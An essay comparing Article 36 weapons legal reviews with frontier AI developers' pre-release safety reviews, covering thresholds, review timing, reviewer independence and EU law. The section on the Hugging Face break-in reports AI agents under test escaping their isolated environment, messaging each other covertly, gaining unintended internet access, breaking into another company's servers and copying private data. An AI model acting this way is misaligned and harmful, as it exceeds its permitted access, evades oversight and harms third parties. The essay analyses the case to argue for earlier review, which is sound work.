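# Legal reviews of new weapons as a model for reviewing frontier AI before release

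## What Article 36 requires and what AI developers do before release

Article 36 is part of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires each state that has joined the treaty to determine, before it uses a new weapon, whether that use would break international law. The state conducts this review itself and need not publish its findings, and no international body inspects the weapon or approves the conclusion. Lawyers call this a legal review, a weapons review or an Article 36 review.

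Companies that build frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their day, also run checks before release. The developer tests its model for dangerous abilities (the usual example is helping to make a biological weapon), adds safeguards where it judges them necessary, and then decides whether to release the model. This process usually has a weaker legal basis than a weapons review, but both leave the judgement to a party that wants to go ahead.

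### The text of the rule

Article 36 is a single sentence. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to "determine whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other rule of international law that binds that state. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) points out that the drafters left key terms undefined. States and scholars have disagreed about those terms ever since.

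"Means of warfare" covers equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack, such as targeting software. A method of warfare is a planned way of using weapons or means, such as an attack by a swarm of drones. The usual reference for the other terms is *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (2006) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to strengthen the law of war. It defines "employment" as normal or expected use. A state need not foresee every possible misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon.

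The phrase "some or all circumstances" covers both weapons that are always unlawful, such as poison, and weapons that are unlawful only in some uses, such as an accurate missile, which can lawfully be fired at a barracks but not at a school. A reviewer can therefore approve a weapon, reject it, or approve it for use only within stated limits. The phrase "any other rule of international law" extends the review beyond international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought. The ICRC's 2021 factsheet, *Legal Review of New Weapons*, gives human rights law and environmental law as examples.

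More than 170 states are party to the Protocol, but Buchan cites a count of fewer than 20 that are known to carry out reviews. The United States and Israel are not party to it but review their weapons anyway. Whether they have to is disputed. The ICRC holds that the duty arguably falls on every state, because states may not use illegal weapons and a state that takes this seriously has to check what it buys. The US government says that it reviews weapons as a matter of policy and that Article 36 is not customary law (law that binds states through their settled practice, whether or not they have signed a treaty). Buchan reads the general duty to "ensure respect" for international humanitarian law as obliging all states to check weapons before they field them. That review would be less demanding than the treaty's, since it could wait until just before fielding and would consider only humanitarian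 law.

### Where the rule came from

Histories of weapons reviews tend to start with the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which a group of states renounced explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes. The states also reserved the right to reach a further agreement whenever someone drew up a precise proposal about "future improvements which science may effect" in armaments. The ICRC treats this as the first international reference to the legal assessment of new military technology, and Buchan counts it as an earlier appearance of the review duty itself.

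Jevglevskaja (2017), in *Legal Review of New Weapons*, disagrees. She examined 13 international weapons instruments that predate the Protocol and found no mechanism resembling Article 36. The wording of the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration seems to support her. The parties planned to settle questions about new weapons together, and the clause recording that plan does not require each state to review its own weapons, so self-review seems to be a later idea.

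Jevglevskaja suggests a likelier predecessor, Germany's legal provisions on land warfare, though she writes only that they "might well be a predecessor". In force since 1961, they required weapons development to comply with existing law. She concludes from the drafting materials of the 1974–1977 diplomatic conference that Germany and the United Kingdom were the key states behind the article, though the official records contain no clear evidence of why states wanted it.

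In 1974, Sweden and the United States both set up formal mechanisms for reviewing their own weapons, the United States through a Defense Department instruction of 16 October. The conference adopted the Protocol in June 1977, and Article 36 made such reviews a duty for every state that joined.

### A rifle round, from request to opinion

Article 36 does not specify how a state should carry out a review, so the ICRC wrote a Guide to help. One part covers which weapons to review, against which rules and on what evidence. The other covers procedure, from choosing the reviewer to keeping records. The Guide is not binding, since the ICRC cannot legislate for states. The ICRC calls its procedural questions "indicative" and leaves each state to choose its own arrangements. However, it interprets the treaty as requiring each state to have a standing formal procedure and to describe that procedure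 to other parties that ask. The ICRC took its examples of practice from the six states that had shared their rules by 2006, which were Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2017) later compiled accounts of the procedure in nine states.

Suppose an army wants a rifle round that pierces body armour better than its present one.

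The department that wants the bullet asks for a review. Belgium's rules call for this at the earliest possible stage, and in any case before the armed forces acquire the weapon. The department also supplies a file describing the bullet's shape, materials, speed, range and accuracy, its intended targets, and how soldiers will use it. If the file isn't detailed enough, the reviewer can ask for more information. Under the US Army regulation that the ICRC cites, the Judge Advocate General, the army's senior lawyer, can require the developer to run experiments, including studies of wound ballistics (what a projectile does inside the body), and can ask the Surgeon General for medical advice.

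The reviewer then applies the law in a fixed order, looking first for a ban on this particular kind of weapon. For a rifle round, the obvious candidate is the Hague Declaration of 1899, which outlaws bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body. The ICRC also lists that ban as customary law. If the ban does not cover the bullet, the reviewer turns to the general rules, here chiefly the rule against superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and weighs the wounds the bullet will cause against the military purpose it serves. If no existing rule covers a weapon, which is hardly ever the case for a bullet, the reviewer turns to the Martens clause, which refers to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

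Suppose tests show that the bullet keeps its shape when fired from a standard rifle but flattens when a longer barrel drives it faster. When a project falls short, Sweden's ordinance requires reviewers to urge the applicant to change the construction, consider a different project or limit the weapon's use. For the bullet, that could mean a thicker jacket, a different round or approval for the standard rifle only. The ICRC wants any such limit included in the rules of engagement or the operating procedures for the weapon, where the weapon's users will see it.

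The review ends with a written opinion from the responsible official. American rules require each Judge Advocate General to keep these opinions in permanent files, which helps when a modified version of the same round comes up for review a few years later. The review does not cover misuse, such as a soldier filing down the tip of the bullet.

### What a developer does

A developer-run review starts from a safety framework, a policy the developer publishes to state which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt.

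*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, traces the idea of such policies to METR's own proposal in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September. According to an early UK government paper on emerging safety practice, the core of these policies is that developers name risk thresholds in advance, tie specific safeguards to each one, and are prepared to pause if the safeguards are missing.

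In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments got 16 companies to make joint safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the commitments were voluntary and that the signatories included firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commit each company to publishing a framework that sets out the thresholds at which it would consider a risk "intolerable", and to not developing or deploying a model if it cannot keep the risk below those thresholds. Four more companies have since joined, and METR counted twelve published policies in December 2025.

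Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes the procedure in some detail. It is the second version of a policy that METR's survey listed under its old name, the Frontier AI Framework.

Meta first writes down a model's likely capabilities, the kind of release it plans, and a "reference class" of comparable models, which it also tests. It then works backwards from catastrophic outcomes involving chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI systems. For each outcome it describes threat scenarios, which are particular ways a model might help bring the outcome about. In one scenario, a model finds and exploits flaws in popular software that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find, and does so far more cheaply. Meta includes only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, impossible today without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or beyond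 repair. It deals with slower harms elsewhere in the company.

Meta then tests the model. Some tests are automatic. In others, people attack the model to draw out dangerous behaviour (red teaming), or researchers measure how much further people get with the model than without it (an uplift study). Meta typically tests a version without safeguards to find the upper bound of the risk. It has no fixed set of tests, and writes that evaluation "remains a nascent science". Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, use the results to place the model at one of three levels.

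| Level | When it applies | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate or lower | The model has relevant abilities but could not substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Meta may release it |
| High | Release could substantially contribute to a threat scenario | Meta may release it only once tested safeguards bring the risk down to moderate |
| Critical | Continued development could itself contribute substantially to a scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and safeguards cannot remove the risk in the planned setting | Meta may continue development only if the catastrophic risks are at acceptable levels, and may release the model only once safeguards bring the risk down to moderate |

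After adding the safeguards, Meta checks whether they work and estimates the remaining risk. Either of the two executives can then ask for more testing, demand further safeguards or approve the release. Swedish weapons reviewers have similar options.

The public record of this work is the system card, in which a developer reports a model's test results and safeguards at release. Meta calls its version a preparedness report and promises that it will include the company's risk assessment, results, safeguards and reasons for its decision, but leave out trade secrets.

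OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a company post from November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment (the company's own use of a model) and release to outsiders. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI believed that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and turn them into attacks with little human guidance. The finding required OpenAI to put stronger safeguards in place but did not rule out release, so it was closer to a weapons review's conditional approval than to a ban.

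Some of this is now law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the EU's Code of Practice commits its signatories to measurable risk tiers. Weapons review developed similarly in the 1970s, when a few states reviewed their weapons voluntarily before a treaty made review a duty. But weapons reviewers apply rules that states agreed with one another, while the thresholds in the Californian law are those "used by the large frontier developer", so the company still chooses them.

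A developer can also change its own rules. Meta's first framework, in the passage that METR reproduces, promised to "stop development" of a model that reached the critical level if Meta could not mitigate the risk. The second drops those words and makes further development depend on safeguards. It is stricter in another respect, because a model now counts as dangerous if it would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, while the first framework required that it "uniquely enable" one. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. By then, Astra had come close to the critical cyber threshold, and OpenAI had not yet announced that Astra met it.

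### Why compare them

Both procedures require a check between development and use, and in both the reviewer has an interest in the outcome. Most states that have set up weapons reviews run them under the ministry of defence, which also wants the weapon. The ICRC accepts this, provided that the reviewers can work impartially. An AI developer that holds a model back loses ground to its rivals. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures, and gave competition as its reason (Sofi, 2026, *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*).

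Sofi does not mention Article 36 but comes closest to the comparison with it. AI companies have begun to hire specialists in chemical weapons and explosives to test what their models can do. Sofi likens them to the verification officers of arms control bodies, but objects that the officers work within treaties and answer to governments, while the specialists answer to a board and a chief executive. The objection is fair if international inspection is the model, but a weapons reviewer in a defence ministry is in much the same position as the company specialist.

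Other writers have drawn on precedents with an outside inspector or regulator. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) draw lessons for AI from five international security agreements, including the one behind the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can inspect nuclear facilities and report violations to the UN Security Council. Sexton's *Check Before Launch* argues for mandatory vetting of frontier models in the United States, citing cars, medicines and nuclear technology as precedents. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, by Shaw, Herzog and Potter, treats AI companies' release decisions as a matter for arms control because those decisions can affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. No published work seems to compare Article 36 reviews with developer-run reviews part by part. Comparisons below that name no author are inferences from the two separate literatures.

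States have had almost fifty years to show what reviewing their own weapons can achieve. If these reviews have kept unlawful weapons out of use, the reason might be something AI developers can copy, such as using expert staff and starting early. Or it might be that states review weapons against a standard they cannot rewrite on their own, which developers lack.

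## What has to be reviewed, and at which stage

A rifle round is clearly a weapon, but a reviewer may have to work out whether Article 36 applies to a piece of software at all before asking whether the software is lawful. The reviewer also has to know when to start, and the treaty requires review to begin long before most people would say a weapon exists.

### Weapons, means and methods

Buchan reports wide agreement that a "weapon" is any instrument a force can use to conduct an attack. The law defines an "attack" as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. Violence includes killing or injuring people, and capturing, destroying or neutralising objects. According to Buchan, some states, including Austria, France, Germany, Japan and New Zealand, also count virtual harm, such as disabling a computer network or deleting data. On that view, software can itself be a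 weapon.

States also treat a "weapon system" as a weapon, so reviewers have to decide which parts belong to the system. The Netherlands and Switzerland include the parts that are integral to the weapon. If an army buys a targeting sensor as a critical component of a missile system, the review of the missile must cover the sensor. Buchan applies this test to Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system. It identifies an incoming projectile, predicts whether it will hit a populated area, calculates when an interception would be safe given the falling debris, launches the interceptor and adjusts its course in flight. Because the chain from detection to interception is unbroken, Buchan treats the whole system, including its software, as one weapon.

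Gospel and Lavender are decision-support systems, which inform human decisions but do not carry them out. Israel used both in the war with Hamas that began in 2023. Both combine data from many sources to suggest targets. Lavender marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, while Gospel identifies buildings and other structures. Human analysts check the suggestions, senior intelligence officers choose the targets, and other officers plan the strikes. Israel often pairs Lavender with Where's Daddy?, which tracks the chosen people to their homes.

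Buchan argues that all three are means of warfare, because they have "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of Israel. SIPRI researchers had already concluded that a surveillance system needs review if the information it processes is used for targeting. Software that finds targets for a force affects what the force can attack, no matter who approves the strike. Buchan excludes systems that only map terrain or help a ship navigate.

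The argument is persuasive, partly because if it were wrong, a force could keep its targeting software out of review by adding a human approval step between the software and the bomb, however little time the human spent on each approval. British practice also supports the argument. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews*, a 2016 account of its procedure, lists laser designators, data links and software that processes target data among the items that need review.

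States also have to review methods of warfare, such as high-altitude bombing, though the term excludes the particular tactics soldiers use on the day. A force that has already reviewed a drone could therefore need another review before sending out hundreds of them as a swarm. Klonowska, a scholar whom Buchan cites, thinks decision-support systems are at least methods of warfare, so a state would have to review them even if they did not count as means of warfare.

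The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and the US Army regulation limits a weapon system to components with a direct injuring or damaging effect. A program that suggests targets injures nobody directly, so the regulation, read literally, would not require a review unless the army built the program into a weapon. Australia includes "targeting devices" in its definition of a weapon, so the same program could need a review there. It could also need one in the United Kingdom.

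The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (Lawand, Coupland and Herby, 2006) advises anyone who is unsure whether a device counts as a weapon to ask the reviewing authority. When British reviewers decide that a device, such as a new tactical radio, is not a weapon, they record the decision in a document called a "non-review". They also consider whether the radio changes the performance of the vehicle or aircraft that carries it, since that platform might then need a fresh review. AI developers could, with little effort, keep a similar short record of why a model did not need a full assessment, so that someone could check the decision later.

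### When a general-purpose model counts

A frontier model can draft a supply order or rank a list of targets, though its developer may have intended neither use. Article 36 has no category for such a product, so whether it needs review depends on what the armed forces plan to do with it. In Buchan's example, a state that is developing surveillance software for its police must review it as soon as it decides that the software would be useful in war. Vestner and Borgesano write in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) that software nobody developed for military purposes should undergo legal review when a state acquires it for use in conflict. This applies even to a product that has been on sale for years, because the ICRC treats a weapon as new if the state is acquiring it for the first time.

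An army could use the same commercial model in three ways. If the model summarises maintenance logs, it presumably needs no review. If the army connects it to surveillance feeds and has it nominate targets, it becomes a means of warfare under Buchan's test. If the army then connects it to a launcher, with no person in between, it is part of a weapon system.

Much military AI is harder to classify. In *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Lieber Institute, 2025), Goussac and Liivoja give the example of AI-enabled vessels designed for reconnaissance and not for inflicting physical harm. They think arguing over the category can make the review less useful. They prefer what the legal scholar Damian Copeland calls a functional approach, in which the state lists a system's functions and reviews those that international law regulates. This would cover systems that don't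 fit any of the treaty's three terms. It would also give reviewers more to do, because military AI can raise questions of human rights law, the law of the sea or space law, and weapons reviews have traditionally centred on the rules about weapons.

Article 36 binds states, so a company that builds a product for the open market does not have to conduct a review. According to Buchan, the company's home state must review the product only if it studies it, for instance when the company applies for an export licence. (The wider duty to ensure respect for humanitarian law also requires states to stop companies from supplying weapons that cannot comply with it.) A commercial AI model may therefore get its first Article 36 review when a military considers adopting it, long after the developer has finished the design. Lawand and colleagues say that a state buying a weapon cannot rely on the seller's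 opinion that the weapon is lawful, or on another state's review. By the same reasoning, a defence ministry could use the test results in a developer's system card but could not treat the card as its own review.

Weapons reviews are a poor precedent for deciding whether a review should cover misuse. A weapons reviewer can leave misuse aside because the state knows who will hold the weapon and what orders they will have. A developer that releases a model to the public does not know who will use it or for what purpose. Much of what developers test for is misuse by strangers, such as getting help with a biological weapon, and leaving it out would remove the most important part of their present reviews.

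### The four stages

Buchan argues that the duty to review a weapon begins as soon as a state studies it, but that the first review can be fairly light. The table gives his account of each stage and the nearest equivalent for a frontier model.

| Stage | What the state is doing | How intensive the review is | Nearest equivalent for a frontier model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Study | Exploring an idea, itself or through companies and universities that it pays | Light | Planning a model and deciding whether to train it |
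| Development | Building and testing prototypes | Usually more intensive | Training the model and testing it along the way |
| Acquisition | Buying from a company or another state | Independent of anything the seller or another state has found | A customer's own checks before buying access |
| Adoption | Preparing to bring the weapon into service | Lighter, if an earlier review found the weapon lawful | Release, or the start of internal deployment |

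Lawand and colleagues recommend that a state that makes its own weapons review them at the design stage, again as it builds and tests prototypes, and in any case before it signs a production contract. A state that buys weapons should, they say, get the technical data from the seller and finish its review before it signs the purchase agreement. This timing is partly meant to save money, since procurement can take years and the state could otherwise end up with a weapon that its army cannot lawfully use. The reviews have to be repeated because a weapon's characteristics and expected uses can change during development.

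States differ on when the first review is due. Norway's directive calls for a review when the armed forces identify an operational need, which is normally before any design exists. The 1974 US instruction required a review before the first production contract, although the US Air Force later told its lawyers to start at the earliest possible stage, including research.

The UK Ministry of Defence ties its reviews to spending decisions. It reviews a project at "Initial Gate", when it commits funds to developing a capability, and again at "Main Gate", when it commits fully to buying a particular piece of equipment. It carries out a last review when the finished equipment enters service. Between reviews, the lawyers stay in constant contact with the procurement team so that they can raise a problem before the ministry has spent much on it. If troops need a weapon quickly, the lawyers can give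 their advice orally and write it up in full afterwards.

An AI developer's large spending decision is the training run, which comes well before release. A developer that reviewed its model only before release would be carrying out Britain's last review without the two before it. By that stage the company has paid for the model and has strong commercial reasons to use it.

AI also makes staged review harder within the military. Goussac and Liivoja observe that buying an AI system can be more like buying a service than buying goods, because the supplier has to keep changing the system to keep it safe and useful. The stages then no longer follow in order, and a modified system may need another review while it is in use. Vestner and Borgesano note that Germany reviews cyber tools, which armed forces often tailor to a single operation, while planning the operation. They think this could also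 work for AI systems.

### What "pre-deployment" leaves out

AI developers usually use "pre-deployment testing" to mean testing before release to customers or the public. By then the model has been trained and evaluated, and often deployed internally for a time. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release (Pistillo 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*), and some models are never released outside the company.

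Pistillo is more concerned about developers using internal models for AI research than for legal work or recruitment. If AI systems do more of the work of designing and training their successors, people may lose the ability to understand or control those successors. Several developers have set thresholds for this capability. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Pistillo observes that companies already test the models they release for such abilities, but the models that would do the research are internal.

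Article 36 covers this period, since it expressly names study and development, but the review it requires concerns only the weapon's eventual use. A lawyer who reviews a missile during development assesses whether firing it in war would be lawful, and the people who run the firing range decide whether it is safe to test. That division of labour makes sense for most weapons because a missile on a test stand does not try to escape, but in July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI did something close to that.

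### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an internal test of agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks, during which the agents escaped the isolated computers that OpenAI had set up for them. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran code on dozens of its servers. They took full control of one server and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July they had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

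The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 and never intended to release. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part by copying some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

The first signs appeared two months before the break-in, during training:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents, which it was not supposed to contact |
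| 26 May | An agent gains internet access that OpenAI did not intend it to have |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 4–5 July | Agent activity causes an outage in an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service; agents regain internet access |
| 10–13 July | Agents obtain Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
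| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An OpenAI security alert leads to an investigation, which links the agents to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. The cybersecurity tests resumed after the service came back.

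A release review could not have caught this in Internal Model 1, because OpenAI was not planning to release it. The tests themselves support release reviews, since OpenAI runs them to find out what its models can do and to decide which safeguards a released product needs. It had given the agents weaker safeguards than its public products have, so even if GPT-5.6 Sol had passed a release review, the protections required for release were not fully in place during the test. The same applies to Meta's tests of models without safeguards. A developer that removes protections for a test must contain the model in some other way.

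According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company's production guardrails would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This is the company's own judgement, made after the event. If it is right, OpenAI already had a tool that could have alerted it to the incident, but had reserved that tool for a later stage.

OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. It quarantined Internal Model 1's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and delayed some of its most advanced training runs. It also promised more isolated test environments and stricter requirements throughout a model's life. These measures go beyond what an early Article 36 review would have provided, because a reviewer who considered only the model's eventual use could have approved it in May without noticing the danger in the test.

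### Whether EU law reaches internal deployment

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their frontier models. The EU's AI Act is less explicit about internal use, and whether it applies is open to argument. Pistillo of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their evaluators, thinks the Act covers most internal deployment. The organisation's own summary, *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), still describes the question as open.

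His argument starts from the Act's scope. The Act applies to providers that put AI systems into service in the EU, and its definition of "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use". A company that makes a system available to its own European staff seems to fit that definition. The Act also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and foreign companies whose systems produce output for use there.

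However, the Act treats systems and models separately. An AI system is a model plus the software and other components that allow it to act. For general-purpose models, the clause on scope mentions only placing them "on the market", and it is unclear whether a model that stays inside the company meets that description. Pistillo responds by citing Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which treats a model as placed on the market once the provider has built it into one of its own systems and put that system into service. Since a model can do very little on its own, almost any serious internal use would meet this condition. He adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would oddly apply to a company's less capable internal systems but exempt its most capable ones.

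The argument's weak point is that it relies on a recital, which can clarify an article but cannot override it. Pistillo himself rejects one reading of another recital for that reason. A company could argue that the legislators deliberately chose different words for systems and models. Still, the recital addresses almost exactly this situation, and a court would need a good reason to ignore it.

Even if Pistillo is right, two exemptions would remain. One covers systems and models that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A developer might claim it for a model that does AI research. Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrow, because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. To separate the two, he draws on EU chemicals law, which limits scientific research to work done under controlled conditions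 with less than a tonne of a substance a year and treats work on scaling up a production process as product research. On that analogy, using a model to build the next commercial model would fall under the Act. But nobody has said what the equivalent of a tonne would be for AI, and Apollo Research accepts that the European Commission might define scientific research more broadly, to include work on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider.

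The other exemption, which matters more for cases like Hugging Face, covers research, testing and development before a company puts a system into service or places it on the market. Even on Pistillo's reading, the Act would probably not apply to a test of a model that nobody in the company yet uses for work.

The EU's Code of Practice partly fills this gap. Its signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and may continue developing the model only if they judge the risks acceptable. This timing is similar to Article 36's. However, Pistillo warns against confusing these duties with the question of internal deployment, because they concern models that the Act already covers. The Act might not cover a research model that its developer never intends to release.

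### Reviewing a system before anyone knows what it can do

The drawback of early review is that the reviewer has little to examine. Goussac and Liivoja write that a legal review requires a full understanding of a capability, including its effects in the expected circumstances of use. This is difficult even for finished AI systems, because developers often cannot explain how a system gets from an input to an output. Buchan adds that a system trained on limited data may act unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings, and that one that keeps learning may develop behaviour that no test revealed. Before training, a frontier model has no behaviour to test. With so little evidence, a reviewer at that stage could end up approving every project or blocking every project.

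Weapons reviewers ask less at the start and review again later. A lawyer can reject a poisoned weapon from the plan alone, but can't assess a weapon's accuracy until there is a prototype. Lawand and colleagues want a new review whenever new evidence appears about a weapon's performance or effects, even after the state has bought it. Only part of this transfers to AI. No treaty bans a type of frontier model the way treaties ban poison, so reviewers could quickly settle few questions about the model itself at an early stage.

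Before a training run or a dangerous test, a reviewer could examine the developer's arrangements, including how well the computers are isolated, who is monitoring the agents and what result would stop the work. Engineers use the term "safety case" for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. A developer could require one before a training run starts and again before it continues. The reviewer would still need some knowledge of the model's abilities, since a strong agent may escape from computers that can hold a weak one, but could start with a cautious estimate and revise it as results came in.

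The reviewer could also look at the test. The one that led to the Hugging Face break-in had 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had answered 198 of them correctly. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and some turned to riskier methods as they went on. Without knowing what Internal Model 1 could do, a reviewer could have asked why more than a fifth of the tasks had no recorded solution, or what an agent was supposed to do when it got stuck.

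OpenAI's later analysis gives some support to reviews during training. It found that unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had both become more common during a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1. OpenAI had improved its monitoring for these behaviours after the incident, so a reviewer in May would not have had the same tools. But an OpenAI team had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. A scheduled review in June could have brought that observation to someone with the authority to stop the tests.

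## Who carries out the review

In several states that review their weapons, the reviewers give legal advice but cannot stop a weapon. A minister or defence chief decides how to act on the advice. States differ in how separate the reviewers are from the officials who want the weapon, and the most separate reviewers do not necessarily have the most power.

### Lawyers and committees

The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes the review procedures of nine states, based on the authorities' answers to a questionnaire. The descriptions are therefore governments' accounts of their own work. The table covers four of the states.

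| State | Who asks for the review | Who signs or decides | Which experts take part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | The team buying the equipment | Two military lawyers sign the advice | Doctors, government scientists, environmental specialists, the companies that build the equipment |
| United States (Army) | The Defense Department has no single rule | The Judge Advocate General gives a legal opinion | Medical staff, safety officers, engineers, software developers |
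| Netherlands | The service that wants the weapon | The Minister of Defence, on a commission's advice | A working group of lawyers, planners, buyers, doctors and officers from each service |
| Sweden | The agency planning the purchase, which must report every weapon project | A delegation appointed by the government | The members themselves, who include lawyers, doctors, officers and arms technologists |

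The British reviewers work at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a defence ministry think tank that also writes military doctrine. The navy, army and air force each supply one lawyer. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the centre is "completely independent" of the three services' chains of command, so an admiral who wants a new torpedo can't give orders to the lawyer reviewing it. But the lawyers are serving officers on three-year tours, and the centre is part of the ministry that buys the weapons.

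One lawyer follows a new technology through its development and drafts the review. The procurement team then reads the draft and can correct factual errors about the equipment, but the lawyers decide the legal conclusion. A second lawyer reviews the work and signs it too.

The United States has no single reviewing body. In the army, the National Security Law Division handles reviews for the Judge Advocate General, while the navy and air force have their own lawyers and regulations. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the lawyers as supporting an acquisition process that other people lead. The lawyers can recommend limits on a weapon's use but can't impose them alone, because other officials write the rules of engagement. The Department of Defense still may not buy a weapon that hasn't met the legal requirements. A 2012 directive added a separate policy review for some autonomous weapons. Two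 under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to approve these weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

The Dutch commission, which dates from 1978, includes both lawyers and the officials who buy equipment. The Chief of Defence chairs it, the director of legal affairs is the deputy chair, and the head of the procurement organisation is a member. The commission works by consensus, so presumably either the lawyers or the buyers can hold out against an opinion they think wrong. The minister then decides, and the decision binds all the armed forces.

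Sweden's delegation is the most independent of the four. It has the status of a government authority but is not part of the government, and it reports to the government once a year. Even so, its arms technologists come from the defence procurement and research agencies. The delegation completes two or three reviews a year and decides whether to approve each project. Its decisions are not legally binding, and agencies can appeal them to the government.

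New Zealand has almost the reverse arrangement. Its reviewer, the Director of Defence Legal Services, works inside the defence organisation, but no weapon may enter service without passing the director's review, and the procedure provides no appeal. Because states keep most results secret, the public can't compare how many unlawful weapons the Swedish and New Zealand systems have stopped. On paper, an insider whose refusal is final offers more protection than an outsider the government can overrule, provided the insider is willing to refuse.

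McClelland (2003), then the British Army lawyer who reviewed all of Britain's land equipment, compared committees with single reviewers in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*. A committee combines several kinds of expertise, but the more senior its members, the less often they can meet, and a request for further evidence may delay a purchase for a long time. A single reviewer can call in experts when needed, but also causes delays if there are too many weapons to review.

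McClelland noticed another weakness in both arrangements. Most reviews start with a request from the project team, but project managers change jobs every two or three years, and a new manager may not know that the weapon needs a review. McClelland therefore recommends reminding managers regularly. As a further safeguard, Norway's committee can start an assessment on its own initiative.

### Why the seller's opinion does not count

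The ICRC's rule that a buyer must do its own review follows from Article 36, which puts the duty on the state acquiring the weapon. Lawand and colleagues base the rule on the ICRC's earlier commentary on the treaty. McClelland adds a practical reason. Manufacturers inevitably concentrate on a weapon's good points in their documents, and they may make impressive claims about its accuracy or effects, or even claim that it is legal.

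Reviewers can still use a manufacturer's data. McClelland expects scientific reports on a foreign weapon to be flattering too, but he accepts them as a basis for review if they address the legal criteria. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the Dutch commission never considers a private manufacturer's assurance that its weapon complies with international law sufficient. It sometimes considers the manufacturer's technical data sufficient, depending on the weapon and on its past experience with the company. If the commission wants more tests, it can ask the armed service or an independent institute to run them, or the manufacturer if the commission sets the requirements. At the very least, the reviewers compare the manufacturer's data with open sources.

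States treat one another's reviews less consistently. The UK Ministry of Defence reviews equipment again even if an ally has already done so, because states have different obligations and sometimes interpret the same obligation differently. The American armed services apply a similar rule among themselves, so if the Navy buys a weapon the Army has approved, it still needs its own review. The Dutch, however, may accept a foreign government's assessment as an assurance if that government explains its reasoning or has a good record, which seems looser than the ICRC's rule. It makes some sense to trust governments more than companies here, because a foreign army that has approved a weapon for itself will have to answer for using it, while the manufacturer mainly wants to sell it.

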